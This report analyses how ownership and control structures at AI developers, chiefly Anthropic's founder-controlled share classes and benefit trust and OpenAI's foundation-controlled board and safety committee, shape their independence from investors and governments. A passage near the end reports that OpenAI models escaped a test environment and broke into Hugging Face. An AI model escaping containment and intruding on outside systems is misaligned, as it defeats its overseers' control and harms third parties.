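# How ownership and control structures affect AI developers' independence from investors and governments

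## What independence means and where pressure comes from

An artificial intelligence (AI) developer is independent to the extent that it can make a decision and keep to it when an investor, a supplier or a government wants a different one. Building the most capable AI systems takes enormous amounts of money and computing capacity, much of which comes from outsiders. A few developers have adopted unusual ownership structures so that the outsiders who fund them do not also control their decisions. At OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, a nonprofit foundation controls the for-profit business. At Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and first sold shares to the public in November 2026, an independent trust elects most of the board, and the seven co-founders hold a narrow majority of the votes on other general matters.

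Suppose a developer has finished a model that would sell well, but its chief executive wants to hold it back for another six months of safety tests. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* reports that Anthropic warned investors in its stock-market filing that its public purpose could lead it to delay or abandon opportunities, even if that reduced near-term shareholder value. Shareholders might force the release by electing new directors, who would appoint a chief executive willing to ship the model. A supplier of computing capacity might make its next delivery depend on the launch, and a government that wanted the model for its own agencies might threaten penalties. If the decision were instead to refuse a military use, shareholders might not much mind, and the main pressure would come from the government.

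So it makes little sense to call a developer independent without saying of whom, and for which decision. Three questions sort out most cases:

- Who can replace the decision-makers? This is formal control, the legal power to elect or remove directors, or to approve or block a company's major decisions. Example: investors with most of the seats on a startup's board can dismiss its founder as chief executive.
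- Who can withhold something the company needs? Such a need is a dependence, whether for money, computing capacity, staff, customers or permits. Example: a cloud provider can refuse the capacity to train the next model.
- Who can compel the company by law? When a government uses or threatens legal or economic penalties to change what a company does, that is state coercion. Example: the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a finding that shuts a supplier out of federal procurement and that a federal court ruled to be unlawful retaliation in August 2026, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*.

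An outsider can have more than one role in relation to an AI developer. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner 2026) reports that Broadcom supplies Anthropic with computing equipment, offers financing to help pay for it, and bought about $1 billion of Anthropic's stock on November 20. That stake is less than a tenth of one percent of the company at the $1.5 trillion valuation expected before the sale, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. Broadcom therefore has little influence as a shareholder, but it may have a good deal as a supplier and possible lender.

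### Who decides what inside a company

A corporation's charter sets out its purpose, its classes of shares and the votes that go with each. In Delaware, where most large American companies incorporate, the charter is called the "certificate of incorporation". Shareholders elect the directors and vote on a few large matters, such as mergers and changes to the charter, but they do not run the business. Executives run it, and the directors oversee them. According to *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025), a startup board's powers include hiring and firing senior management, approving budgets and pay, and guiding long-term choices such as a sale of the company. Executives make the daily decisions, usually including when a model is ready for release.

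A shareholder who wants the delayed model released therefore cannot order its release and must act through the board. The same is true of bodies that exist to protect a mission. Anthropic's trust, for example, can elect and remove a majority of the directors, but NDTV Profit found nothing in the prospectus that lets the trust dismiss the chief executive directly.

An ordinary share carries both votes and economic rights, meaning a claim on dividends and sale proceeds, but a company's charter can separate them. Anthropic's co-founders jointly vote one special share that has 50.1% of the votes on general matters and no economic rights. Public investors together have the remaining 49.9%, and the value of their shares rises and falls with the business. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* describes this split as the difference between owning a company and controlling its decisions. Investors can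 also hold economic rights without votes. Amazon and Google had put some $6 billion into Anthropic by 2024, and its general counsel, Brian Israel, told TIME that year that neither of them owned voting shares.

Startups normally work very differently. Venture capital firms, which invest in young companies, ask for board seats and preferred shares with extra privileges, and according to Fan and Nguyen, they often end up with most of the votes as a group. Founders start with full control and lose some of it with each funding round. Investors in a typical startup can therefore replace its management, and the delayed model would probably be released before long unless they agreed with the delay.

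### The public benefit corporation

Since August 2013, Delaware has offered a legal form called the public benefit corporation, or PBC. Anthropic and OpenAI's for-profit company are both PBCs. A PBC has shareholders and seeks profits like any other company, but its charter must name at least one specific public benefit. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* also requires the board to balance the shareholders' financial interests, the best interests of those materially affected by the company's conduct, and the named benefit. Practical Law (2020) gives employees, creditors, customers and suppliers as examples of those affected. Anthropic's charter commits it to developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly, so that humanity gains from the technology in the long run.

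The statute attaches no weights to the three interests that directors must balance. Directors may put safety ahead of revenue for a given launch, or revenue ahead of safety. Israel told TIME that the form gives a board "a flexibility, not a mandate". The law treats directors as having met their duties if the decision was informed and disinterested and was not one "that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve", a standard that is very easy to meet.

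How much flexibility it adds is debatable. In *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*, the legal scholar Weiss points out that directors of ordinary Delaware companies already have wide discretion to spend money on safety, as long as they can plausibly say it serves shareholders in the long run, and that courts rarely second-guess them. A board that delays a model to avoid a disaster and the lawsuits that would follow can easily make that argument.

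The two forms differ more when control of the company is for sale. Directors of an ordinary Delaware company must then seek the highest value reasonably available to shareholders, a rule known as *Revlon* after a 1986 case. In July 2026 Delaware's Court of Chancery held, for the first time in a written decision, that this rule does not bind the directors of a PBC. The case, described in *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties* (Greco and Guarnera, 2026), concerned MPower Financing, a PBC that was running short of cash and close to breaching the terms of its debts. Two of its lenders offered new financing that would let them raise their combined holding of common stock from about 25% to nearly 85%, and a committee of independent directors accepted. Other shareholders sued over the committee's search for a better offer. They conceded that the committee was disinterested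 and did not challenge how it balanced the other interests, and they lost. The court left open whether it might review future PBC sales more strictly.

The ruling should reassure a public benefit corporation (PBC) board that wants to reject a wealthy bidder for the sake of its mission. But the decision it protected was a board's choice to hand control to its lenders because the money had run out. The PBC form protects directors' judgment whether they use it to resist investors or to give them control.

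Only shareholders can sue directors for neglecting the public purpose, and only if they own enough stock. Under the Delaware Code, the plaintiffs must together own at least 2% of the shares or, if the company is listed on a stock exchange, shares worth at least $2 million if that is less. Anthropic's listing therefore made it much easier for shareholders to qualify. Two percent of a company worth $1.5 trillion would be $30 billion, while $2 million is about 22,500 shares at the $88.91 closing price that Zinner gives for November 20. Plenty of funds and some individuals could hold that many. Winning is still hard, because directors' decisions only have to clear a low bar. There is also no reason to expect that the shareholders who sue will want more caution.

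The intended beneficiaries of a public benefit corporation (PBC) have no claim of their own. Under the statute, directors expressly owe no duty to anyone because of that person's interest in the public benefit. State attorneys general oversee nonprofits but, as Weiss notes, not PBCs. At least every two years, the company must give its shareholders a report on how it has promoted its purpose, including objectives, standards and facts, but it doesn't have to publish the report unless its charter or bylaws require it.

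The public benefit corporation (PBC) form specifies what directors must weigh but not who the directors are. Shareholders who dislike how a board balances those considerations don't need to sue if they can elect a different board.

### Why developers want insulation, and how far votes provide it

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the case to TIME in terms of externalities, which are harms that fall on people outside a transaction. He named the risk of AI models acting autonomously, national security, and economic disruption. If a model injures people who neither bought it nor own the company, the loss may never show up in the share price, and investors who look only at that price will give the harm too little weight. The other half of the argument concerns speed. Israel said that having the best model on the market early brings a clear economic advantage, while every extra week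 of testing gives safety researchers more confidence, and that the two are "at least theoretically in tension". Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* gives the same reason for the trust, saying that leaders should have an incentive to evaluate models for catastrophic risk rather than to be first to market above all else. These are the company's accounts of its own motives and should be read with some skepticism, but the reasoning doesn't depend on them, because any developer in a race has an incentive to cut testing short.

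Weiss calls such arrangements "aligned structuring", which means dividing control and economic rights so that a company's decisions follow the public interest rather than profit. He finds three departures from normal startup practice. Developers give control to outsiders with no financial stake, whom he calls Alignment Stewards. They may cap what investors can earn, as OpenAI did in 2019 when it limited its first investors' returns to 100 times their investment. And they choose a legal form other than the ordinary corporation. He is sceptical of all three. He argues, for instance, that caps do little to restrain an investor who mainly wants early access to the technology or to sell more cloud computing. He cites a survey of 79 corporate investment arms in which only 11% ranked financial goals above strategic ones.

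His main doubt is that votes are only one source of control. Venture investors pay in stages, so a company that is spending its cash quickly has to keep them happy, and if they refuse the next instalment, other investors may take the refusal as a warning. In his example, a company under a perfectly public-spirited controller is about to release its only product. A safety feature would add 10 units to the product's value to society but make it slightly less profitable. The investor, who cares only about profit, threatens to close the company by cutting off funds unless it releases the product at once. Closure is worth zero to society.

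| Product's value without the feature | Value with it | Controller left alone | Controller under threat | Loss caused by the threat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −15 | −5 | Releases nothing (0) | Releases nothing (0) | 0 |
| −5 | 5 | Adds the feature and releases (5) | Lets the company close (0) | 5 |
| 5 | 15 | Adds the feature and releases (15) | Releases without the feature (5) | 10 |

In the bottom row, the controller gives in without being corrupt or weak. Given the threat, yielding is the right choice, because a useful product with a worse risk profile is better than no product. Only someone who would rather see the company die could refuse, and Weiss thinks society would be worse off with such people in charge.

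The example assumes a company with no cash and an investor who will walk away. Anthropic in late 2026 fits these assumptions poorly. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as showing $131 billion on hand and counts roughly $800 billion in commitments for computing capacity, so the company is probably now more vulnerable to pressure from its suppliers than from its investors. Staff can also apply pressure by threatening to leave. OpenAI's board used its legal power to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, but took him back within five days, after nearly 670 of some 700 employees had threatened to leave for Microsoft. Weiss concludes that anyone studying control of an AI company should ask which of its backers, founders or staff it could least survive without.

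Insulation may also cost money. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that PBC status could lead some investors to discount the stock, and Weiss worries that unusual structures scare off capital and talent. Anthropic nevertheless estimated that it would keep about $117 billion from its offering and a private sale alongside it. That estimate fits Weiss's caveat that a few elite companies can withstand these disadvantages, but it is weak evidence about the median startup.

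### Independence is not good conduct

An insulated leader can use the freedom to delay a dangerous model, or to rush out one that nervous shareholders would have stopped. Weiss separates two ways in which decision-makers fail the public. They may gain from a harmful choice (a conflict problem), or they may mean well but misjudge the risk (a competence problem). Removing the financial stake helps with conflicts but not with competence. It may even hurt, because founders usually understand their technology better than any outside director, and an outsider who distrusts them may block a harmless product. The skills that matter also depend on the product. If an AI system controls nuclear missiles, the consequences of failure are obvious and the engineering is hard, whereas a system that picks songs is simple to engineer but has effects on culture that are hard to foresee.

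Mowshowitz, who follows the AI companies closely and often criticizes them, expects Anthropic's founders to run it more or less indefinitely. He thinks the filing plays down both the danger of the technology and the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. A prospectus is a sales document as well as a legal one, so its tone is weak evidence of what the founders would do under pressure. Still, if he is right about the founders, outside shareholders have little recourse. UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights* reports the company's own warnings that the interests of the trust and the founders may differ from those of other shareholders, and that the structure could make it harder for shareholders to vote directors out.

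Critics object that a chief executive who doesn't answer to shareholders may not answer to anyone. Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, who as OpenAI board members voted to dismiss Altman, later argued that self-regulation by AI companies will be unenforceable without outside oversight, especially under the pressure of immense profits. Daniel Colson of the AI Policy Institute, a research group, told TIME that he preferred Anthropic's structure to OpenAI's but considered such structures "extremely illegitimate" for governing the most advanced AI. All three want governments to step in, which would deliberately make developers less independent of the state. A structure strong enough to resist an abusive government might also resist a legitimate regulator.

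Fan and Nguyen ask whether AI startups that write lofty goals into their governance neglect ordinary governance, and they propose changing corporate law to require every AI startup to have a safety committee on its board. Anthropic already has a safety and risk committee, which had two directors at the time of its filing, according to KSL. A mandatory committee would make some directors responsible for reviewing the delayed model's test results, but whoever elects the board could still replace those directors.

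## Founder control through shares with extra votes

Dual-class stock can let founders keep control of a company after selling most of it, by giving them a majority of the votes without a majority of the shares. The company issues some shares with more votes than others for the same economic stake, reserves those shares for the founders, and sells ordinary shares to everyone else. If outside shareholders then object to a decision, such as holding back a finished model for more safety tests, they can't vote in a board that would reverse it.

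### How a small stake becomes a majority

Suppose that a founder owns a fraction *f* of a company's equity in shares with *n* votes each, and that everyone else's shares have one vote. The founder's share of all votes is then:

*nf* / (*nf* + 1 − *f*)

If a founder's shares carry *n* votes each and all other shares carry one, the founder has a majority of the votes whenever their fraction of the equity, *f*, is greater than 1/(*n* + 1). With ten votes per share, a common ratio, the founder needs just over one eleventh of the equity, or 9.1%. A founder with 13% of the equity has 1.3 / (1.3 + 0.87), or about 60%, of the votes.

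| Founder's share of the equity | Votes at 1 per share | Votes at 10 per share | Votes at 20 per share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 34% | 51% |
| 13% | 13% | 60% | 75% |
| 20% | 20% | 71% | 83% |

At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg's stake of roughly 13%, almost all of it in ten-vote shares, gives him about 60% of the votes, so he can decide the election of every director. Alphabet, Google's parent company, also has ten-vote shares, and its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together hold a majority of the votes. Alphabet also has shares with no votes, which reduce the stake founders need for control. If half of the outsiders' shares have no vote, a founder with ten-vote shares needs only about 4.8% of the equity for a majority. SpaceX now contains the AI developer xAI. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* contrasts SpaceX's recent listing, which concentrated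 power in Elon Musk, with Anthropic's plan to spread power among seven people.

A founder can still lose this voting majority when the company raises money by selling stock. If the company in the 13% example sells new one-vote shares equal to half its existing stock, the founder's stake drops to 8.7% and the founder's share of the votes to just under 49%. AI developers sell a lot of stock to pay for computing capacity, so they face this risk more than most companies. Giving shares away has a similar effect, because ten-vote shares usually turn into one-vote shares when they change hands.

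### A share worth a fixed percentage

Each of Anthropic's seven co-founders has pledged to give away 80% of their Anthropic equity, according to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). After the November offering, the seven together owned about 22% of Class A, the ordinary voting stock. If each of those shares had carried ten votes, the co-founders would have held about 74% of the total vote at first, but only about 32% after donating 80% of their shares, with the donated shares dropping to one vote each.

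Palantir, a data-analysis company with many government customers, found a way round this problem when it listed in 2020. Its three founders have a special class of stock whose votes adjust to bring their total to 49.999999%, provided that they keep a minimum number of shares between them. Anthropic's version is stronger because its single Class F share has 50.1% of the general vote by itself, and the founders' ordinary shares add to that. According to UA.News, Anthropic told investors that its governance structure has no direct precedent among public companies. The idea of a fixed percentage came from Palantir, though Anthropic's claim may be fair for the arrangement as a whole.

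Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its application to sell shares to the public, describes the company's five classes of common stock.

| Anthropic class | Main holders | Votes | Economic rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the co-founders and other investors | One per share, and 49.9% of the general vote in total | Full |
| F | The Founder LLC (one share) | 50.1% of the general vote | None |
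| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Elects and removes a majority of directors, with no general vote | None |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters only | None |
| N | Strategic partners such as Amazon and Google, and Anthropic's own Public Benefit Fund | None, except where the law requires them | The same as Class A |

"General vote" here means a vote by shareholders as a whole, including votes to elect the directors the trust does not choose. According to Zinner, those directors hold three of the seven seats.

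According to Libnanews's description of the final prospectus, the Class F share's number of votes depends on how much voting stock exists on the date chosen for each vote. To have 50.1% of the total, the share must have 50.1/49.9 times as many votes as all the Class A shares together. The founders' percentages imply that roughly 7.5 billion Class A shares existed after the offering, so the Class F share would have had about 7.53 billion votes. If Anthropic sold another billion Class A shares, the Class F share would gain slightly more than a billion votes, so the buyers' voting power would come entirely from other Class A holders.

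In Anthropic's offering, each founder sold 3,378,378 shares, worth about $280 million at the $83 offer price, while the company issued hundreds of millions of new ones. According to Financial Express, each founder's stake in Class A fell from 3.6–3.7% to about 3.2%. The Class F share still carried 50.1% of the general vote.

In practice, the founders' margin is wider than the 50.1 to 49.9 split of all possible votes, because many shareholders never vote. If the holders of a fifth of the Class A shares didn't vote, the Class F share would have nearly 56% of the votes cast.

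The founders also vote their own Class A shares. Financial Express puts each founder's voting power after the offering at 1.6% of the total. Together the seven founders' shares add 11.2%, which gives them about 61% when they all vote the same way. If they gave away 80% of their shares and the votes went with them, the total would fall to about 52%. They may keep some of those votes, though, because a founder can hold the votes on shares in a charitable account. Dario Amodei has irrevocable proxies, or permanent authority to vote on the owner's behalf, over about 4.6 million shares that belong to donor-advised funds, which are charitable investment accounts. He has 237 million shares of his own.

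### Four people out of seven

The Class F share belongs to the Founder LLC, whose members are Dario and Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. Each member has one vote in the LLC regardless of how much stock they own, and a majority decides how to vote the Class F share. Any four members can therefore direct 50.1% of the general vote, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out. They would win even if the other three members and every other Class A holder voted against them. Benjamin Mann, who has worked at Anthropic since January 2021 and is often called a co-founder, is not a member of the LLC.

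Some decisions need more than a simple majority of the founders, according to Libnanews. If no majority of the founders agrees, the Class F votes generally split in the same proportions as the Class A votes, as long as enough Class A holders vote. For example, if Class A holders vote 70 to 30 for a shareholder proposal while the founders are deadlocked, the Class F votes also split 70 to 30 and the proposal passes. Outside investors could then decide the result, although the founders hold more than a fifth of Class A shares.

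Seven founders who all vote yes or no can't tie, so a deadlock on a simple question would require an abstention or a departure. Departures also leave power with fewer people. If each remaining founder still has one vote and a simple majority still decides, three people would be enough when five founders were left, and two when three were left. Those two could decide every general vote at a company that investors valued at about $1.5 trillion when it listed.

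Anthropic's arrangement has a sunset clause, a rule that ends special voting rights after a set time or, in this case, after certain events. If fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 consecutive days, a further 450-day period begins, after which Anthropic takes back the Class F share without paying for it. The two periods together last almost 18 months. Other events, such as dissolving the Founder LLC, can also end the arrangement.

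The founders' control has no fixed end date, so they could keep it for decades if three of them stayed. Mowshowitz expects the share to last well past the date when Anthropic anticipates the "singularity", a point at which AI advances too quickly for people to foresee what comes next. If he is right, the sunset clause would not limit the founders during the years when their decisions matter most.

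Ordinary shareholders would not gain control of the board even after the Class F share was gone. Class A holders would then decide general matters and elect the directors whom the trust does not choose, but the trust would still choose most of the directors as long as its own share remained. Anthropic would also divide the board into three groups with three-year terms, KSL reports, so shareholders could vote on only about a third of the seats in a given year. Large American companies have mostly abandoned this defence against hostile takeovers this century, because electing all directors annually makes a board more responsive to shareholders.

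### What outside investors can no longer do

The usual way to take over a company against its board's wishes is a tender offer, in which a bidder offers to buy shares directly from their owners. This can't give a bidder control of Anthropic. A bidder who bought every Class A share that the founders don't own would have less than 39% of the general vote. Buying shares from Amazon and Google, its big partners, wouldn't help either. They own 14.6% and 13.4% of Anthropic's stock, according to Zinner, and their Class N shares generally become voting Class A shares when an unaffiliated buyer acquires them. But these new Class A shares would join a pool that still had only 49.9% of the general vote, because the Class F share would gain votes to match.

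A proxy fight, in which an investor nominates rival directors and asks the other shareholders to vote for them, is cheaper than a takeover. If a fund wanted to punish Anthropic for delaying a model by six months, it would have to outvote the Class F share to win the three contested seats, and those three would still be a minority of the board. The Class F share would also defeat an attempt to remove those directors between elections. Besides warning investors about voting directors out, Anthropic told them that the structure could make unwanted mergers and tender offers more difficult, UA.News reports. That wording understates the difficulty in general votes, at least while four founders agree. Anthropic is also a "controlled company" under Nasdaq rules, which exempts it from some requirements for independent directors. KSL reports that the company has used the exemption to put its president,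 Daniela Amodei, on the committee that nominates directors.

The 50.1% mostly lets the founders block decisions. In Delaware a merger normally needs the approval of both the directors and the shareholders, so the founders can stop a merger the board favours but can't complete one without its approval. They also can't use the Class F share to elect the trust's four directors. Zuckerberg's ten-vote shares, by contrast, let him choose all of Meta's board.

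Investors keep several other ways to apply pressure:

- They can sell. A falling share price makes pay in stock less attractive to staff and makes the next sale of shares more expensive.
- They can refuse to buy new shares. This matters less soon after the November offering, although Zinner reports that about $70.7 billion of Anthropic's contractual commitments fell due in the twelve months after September 30.
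- They can sue the directors, although courts give a public benefit corporation's board wide latitude.
- Partners with few or no votes can use their contracts, as lenders and suppliers do.
- In rare cases they can vote as a separate class. Delaware law generally gives the holders of a class a say on charter changes that would worsen that class's own rights, even if the shares have no votes otherwise.

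Governments need no shares to apply pressure, so extra votes for the founders offer no direct protection against them.

### Whether founder control serves shareholders

Dual-class stock has become much more common. Lichtenberg cites data from Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Across all industries the share was 41%, compared with about 10% over the previous four and a half decades. Large investors have objected to the practice for years, but they also want to own the technology companies that insist on it.

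Investors in technology companies with dual-class stock have done well. Ritter compared technology companies that have listed since 1980 with similar stocks. In the three years after listing, companies with dual-class stock outperformed by about 19 percentage points, while those with a single class underperformed by 2.4 points. But it's hard to tell whether the extra votes contributed. Founders of the most promising companies have the most bargaining power, so they are the most likely to get extra votes, and their companies would probably have done well anyway. Three years is also too short to show what happens when a founder runs out of ideas.

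The main academic argument against the practice, made by Lucian Bebchuk and Kobi Kastiel in *The Untenable Case for Perpetual Dual-Class Stock* (2017), is that a founder may be the best person to run a company when it goes public, but this advantage tends to fade as the business and its markets change, while the costs of entrenchment grow. A founder who sells shares over time but keeps the votes bears less and less of the loss from bad decisions. Bebchuk and Kastiel propose that special voting rights should expire after a fixed period unless the other shareholders vote to extend them. Research on companies' market values broadly supports their argument. In *The Life-Cycle of Dual Class Firm Valuation*, Martijn Cremers, Beni Lauterbach and Anete Pajuste found that dual-class companies tend to start out with higher valuations than similar single-class companies and lose that advantage as they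 age.

Anthropic's design looks poor by that standard, because it has no fixed expiry date and the founders' pledge would greatly widen the gap between their votes and their economic stake. Lichtenberg notes that each co-founder could give away 98% of their shares and still have a say over the controlling vote. But Bebchuk and Kastiel are concerned with shareholders' money, while Anthropic's case for founder control is that shareholders' interests should sometimes come second. On that view a smaller stake is an advantage, because founders with less to gain from a rising share price should find it easier to delay a profitable but dangerous model.

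The advantage is easy to exaggerate, since a fifth of each founder's holding would still be worth around $4 billion at the closing price on November 20. The studies of returns and valuations don't resolve the question, because they measure what shareholders earned and leave out harm to everyone else.

### Whom the founders answer to

Anthropic warned investors in its filing that Class A holders generally can't change the result of any shareholder vote, "regardless of how they vote". It justified the founders' extra votes by saying that the seven founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". Before the filing, *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* (Weinberg and Pau, 2026) had reported a plainer reason from two people familiar with the plans, who said the extra votes would help protect the founders from outside shareholder pressure.

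Critics object that a small group is giving itself power that no outsider can take back. Protos calls seven people a concerningly small number and says that public shareholders must take the founders' fitness on faith. Investors could choose not to buy the stock on these terms, although index funds have less choice because they buy whatever is in the index they follow. People who own no shares but might be harmed by Anthropic's models never agreed to the arrangement, and a founder who misjudges a risk is as dangerous to them as an investor who ignores it.

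Meta's record suggests that outside shareholders do not always push for less caution. For years, according to The Straits Times, Meta resisted activist shareholders who raised children's safety at its annual meetings. In August 2026 it agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns over the issue. These investors wanted safeguards but had no prospect of outvoting Zuckerberg, though nobody can know whether their proposals would have prevented the harm. Founder control makes a developer safer only if its founders are, and remain, more careful than the shareholders they overrule.

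Anthropic's better argument is that its arrangement spreads power among the founders. Amodei cannot cast the Class F share alone, so a reckless chief executive would need three other founders' support to direct it. This differs from Meta and SpaceX, though perhaps less than the four-vote requirement makes it appear. The seven have stayed together since they left OpenAI, and some have known one another for more than a decade. Two are brother and sister, and they need only two more votes for a majority. The other five hold senior jobs at the company the siblings run. Friends and colleagues are less likely than strangers to cast votes that could lead to one of them losing his job, even if they argue hard in private.

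The Long-Term Benefit Trust is the stronger check, because it chooses four of the seven directors without needing the founders' votes. That majority could dismiss Amodei even if all seven founders wanted him to stay. Mowshowitz reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. If so, the trust can restrain the founders only while much of the staff is unwilling to side with the founders.

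## Control by a charitable foundation at OpenAI

A charity, the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the whole board of the for-profit company, OpenAI Group PBC, although it owns only about a quarter of the stock. This arrangement prevents investors from choosing the company's directors and doesn't require giving its founders extra votes. The Foundation has no shares for outsiders to buy, and its directors must serve its stated purpose. State attorneys general enforce that duty, so the structure that weakens investors also gives government officials a way to influence the company.

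### From donations to uncapped stock

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a non-stock corporation, a Delaware form without shareholders (certificate of incorporation, in OpenAI, 2017). Its sitting directors chose new ones, and donors could earn no return on the money they gave. The charity's articles, quoted in *An Open Letter* by Not For Private Gain, a campaign by former OpenAI staff, lawyers and other critics, give its purpose as ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms people at most valuable work, benefits all of humanity rather than "the private gain of any person".

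In 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary to raise more money than donors would give. Investors could earn a return up to a cap, and any profit above it belonged to the nonprofit. The nonprofit's board ran the subsidiary directly, and the operating agreement put the mission ahead of profit. The subsidiary later became a limited liability company. Weiss notes that the owners of such a company can modify or even eliminate its managers' duties. He also thinks that caps can work against safety, because investors who can't profit from a company's distant success have less reason to give up money today for stricter standards that might pay off later.

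Investors had no vote to overrule OpenAI's nonprofit board. When the board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, employees forced it to take him back by threatening to leave.

In December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan to end the nonprofit's control. A public benefit corporation would run the business, and the nonprofit would become a minority shareholder and hire staff for charitable work in health care, education and science. Press reports put the nonprofit's proposed stake at about $30 billion, or 9% to 19% of the company, depending on the valuation used.

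In May 2025, OpenAI changed its plan and kept the nonprofit in control. In a letter to California's attorney general, OpenAI (2025) said that the nonprofit's board had made this decision after talking to civic leaders and to the attorneys general of California and Delaware. Delaware gives the two officials a larger role, saying that OpenAI changed its plan after their "engagement and prompting". Not For Private Gain objected in a follow-up letter that the new company's directors would still have no primary duty to the mission unless its charter imposed one. The restructuring completed on October 28, 2025 partly addressed this objection.

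| Arrangement | Who chose the directors in charge of the business | What investors could earn | What those directors owed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit, 2015 | The sitting directors | Nothing | Loyalty to the charitable mission |
| Capped-profit subsidiary, 2019 | The nonprofit's sitting directors | Up to a cap, 100 times the investment for the first investors | The mission ahead of profit |
| Plan of December 2024, abandoned | Shareholders, with the nonprofit in the minority | No cap, as OpenAI made clear in May 2025 | At best, a balance between the mission and returns |
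| Recapitalization, October 2025 | The Foundation | No cap | The mission alone on safety and security, a balance on everything else |

Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) calls the new structure much better than the 2024 plan but worse than the one it replaced. For example, Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology excluded AGI under the old structure, so the nonprofit could have decided not to sell AGI at all. The Foundation now has no special say over AGI beyond its powers over directors and safety.

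### How the Foundation controls the board

The Foundation's power comes from OpenAI's Class N stock, which carries the sole right to appoint the directors of OpenAI Group. The Foundation can also remove them by a vote of its own board. According to the agreement that the California Attorney General (2025) signed with OpenAI, the company needs the Foundation's written approval to:

- change its mission or its corporate governance guidelines
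- agree to a sale of the company or of its material assets
- issue more of OpenAI's Class N stock
- create other stock that votes on directors, with an exception for Class B stock that it issues in acquisitions or that its charter newly authorizes
- amend its charter or bylaws in a way that singles out the Foundation's special rights for harm.

These approvals make OpenAI's Class N stock difficult to dilute, but the agreement leaves the Foundation's board to decide whether to give the stock up.

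Shareholders other than the Foundation can't appoint directors, but they can remove some. Not For Private Gain reads the charter as allowing a two-thirds vote of shareholders to dismiss a director, as long as the other shareholders remove no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. If each ordinary share has one vote and the Foundation votes its 26% against a removal, holders of about 90% of the remaining shares would have to vote for it. Microsoft had about 27% at the recapitalization, so the remaining shareholders, with 47%, could not have reached two thirds over the Foundation's opposition without Microsoft.

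The Foundation would then fill the empty seats. Investors who wanted a finished model released early could remove up to three members of a nine-person board in a year, but they could not choose replacements who would vote for the release. Their power is mostly a threat to individual directors, who might become more careful about offending large shareholders.

The two boards have almost the same members, which weakens the Foundation's control much more. OpenAI's *Our structure* lists eight Foundation directors, including Altman, and all of them except Zico Kolter also sat on the company's board. OpenAI says that this avoids "fragmented governance". In July 2026, it added David Vélez and Robin Vince to both boards. Each of them runs a company that is a significant OpenAI customer. If nobody left, nine of the Foundation's ten directors now also sit on the company board they oversee.

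Not For Private Gain points out that if the directors are loyal mainly to the company, the Foundation's powers would protect them from big shareholders such as Microsoft but do little to hold them to the mission. The directors would still be independent of investors, but in the same way as founders whose shares carry extra votes.

OpenAI promised the two states that, within a year of the recapitalization, the Foundation would have a second director who does not sit on the company's board. In September 2026, a month before the deadline, Not For Private Gain (2026) reported that OpenAI had not yet named one. Two such directors out of ten could dissent, but would not change the result of a vote.

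### What the safety committee can stop

The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee has the powers most relevant to the delayed-model example. It can require OpenAI to reduce a risk, and it can halt a release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. OpenAI agreed to back these powers with a contract that gives the committee an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. Kolter chairs the committee, attends the company's board meetings as an observer and receives the same information as its directors.

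The charter also requires the company's directors to consider only the mission, and not shareholders' financial interests, when they decide on safety and security. A normal PBC board may put safety first but doesn't have to. OpenAI's rule does not clearly extend to other decisions where profit and mission could conflict, such as lobbying. OpenAI hasn't published its definition of "safety and security" or the 2024 board resolution that sets out the committee's authority, so outsiders can't tell exactly which decisions the rule covers. It is unclear, for example, whether the committee reviewed OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon.

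Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. Kolter has since provided the best public evidence that the Foundation's powers work. He testified in May 2026 that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, that its requests for more information had held up other models, and that nobody had resisted. But he was describing his own committee, and he did not say how long the delays lasted or what they cost. The lack of resistance may mean that the committee has not yet asked for anything very expensive.

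A harder test came in July 2026, when OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. On June 27, OpenAI staff had linked suspicious activity to the evaluation but advised that stopping it "was not required". Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the committee heard of these warnings. The committee's clearest power is to stop a release, but OpenAI had not released the models that caused this harm.

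Not For Private Gain also found no sign that the Foundation employed anyone to help the committee oversee the company. The committee's members are part-time directors, and as of September 2026 the Foundation had no chief executive. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the Foundation was a "grantmaking organization" and the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". The campaign opposed the restructuring from the start and usually interprets missing information unfavourably, but Taylor's description fits poorly with an agreement under which the Foundation is supposed to check the company's work on safety.

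### The stakes since 2025 and the postponed listing

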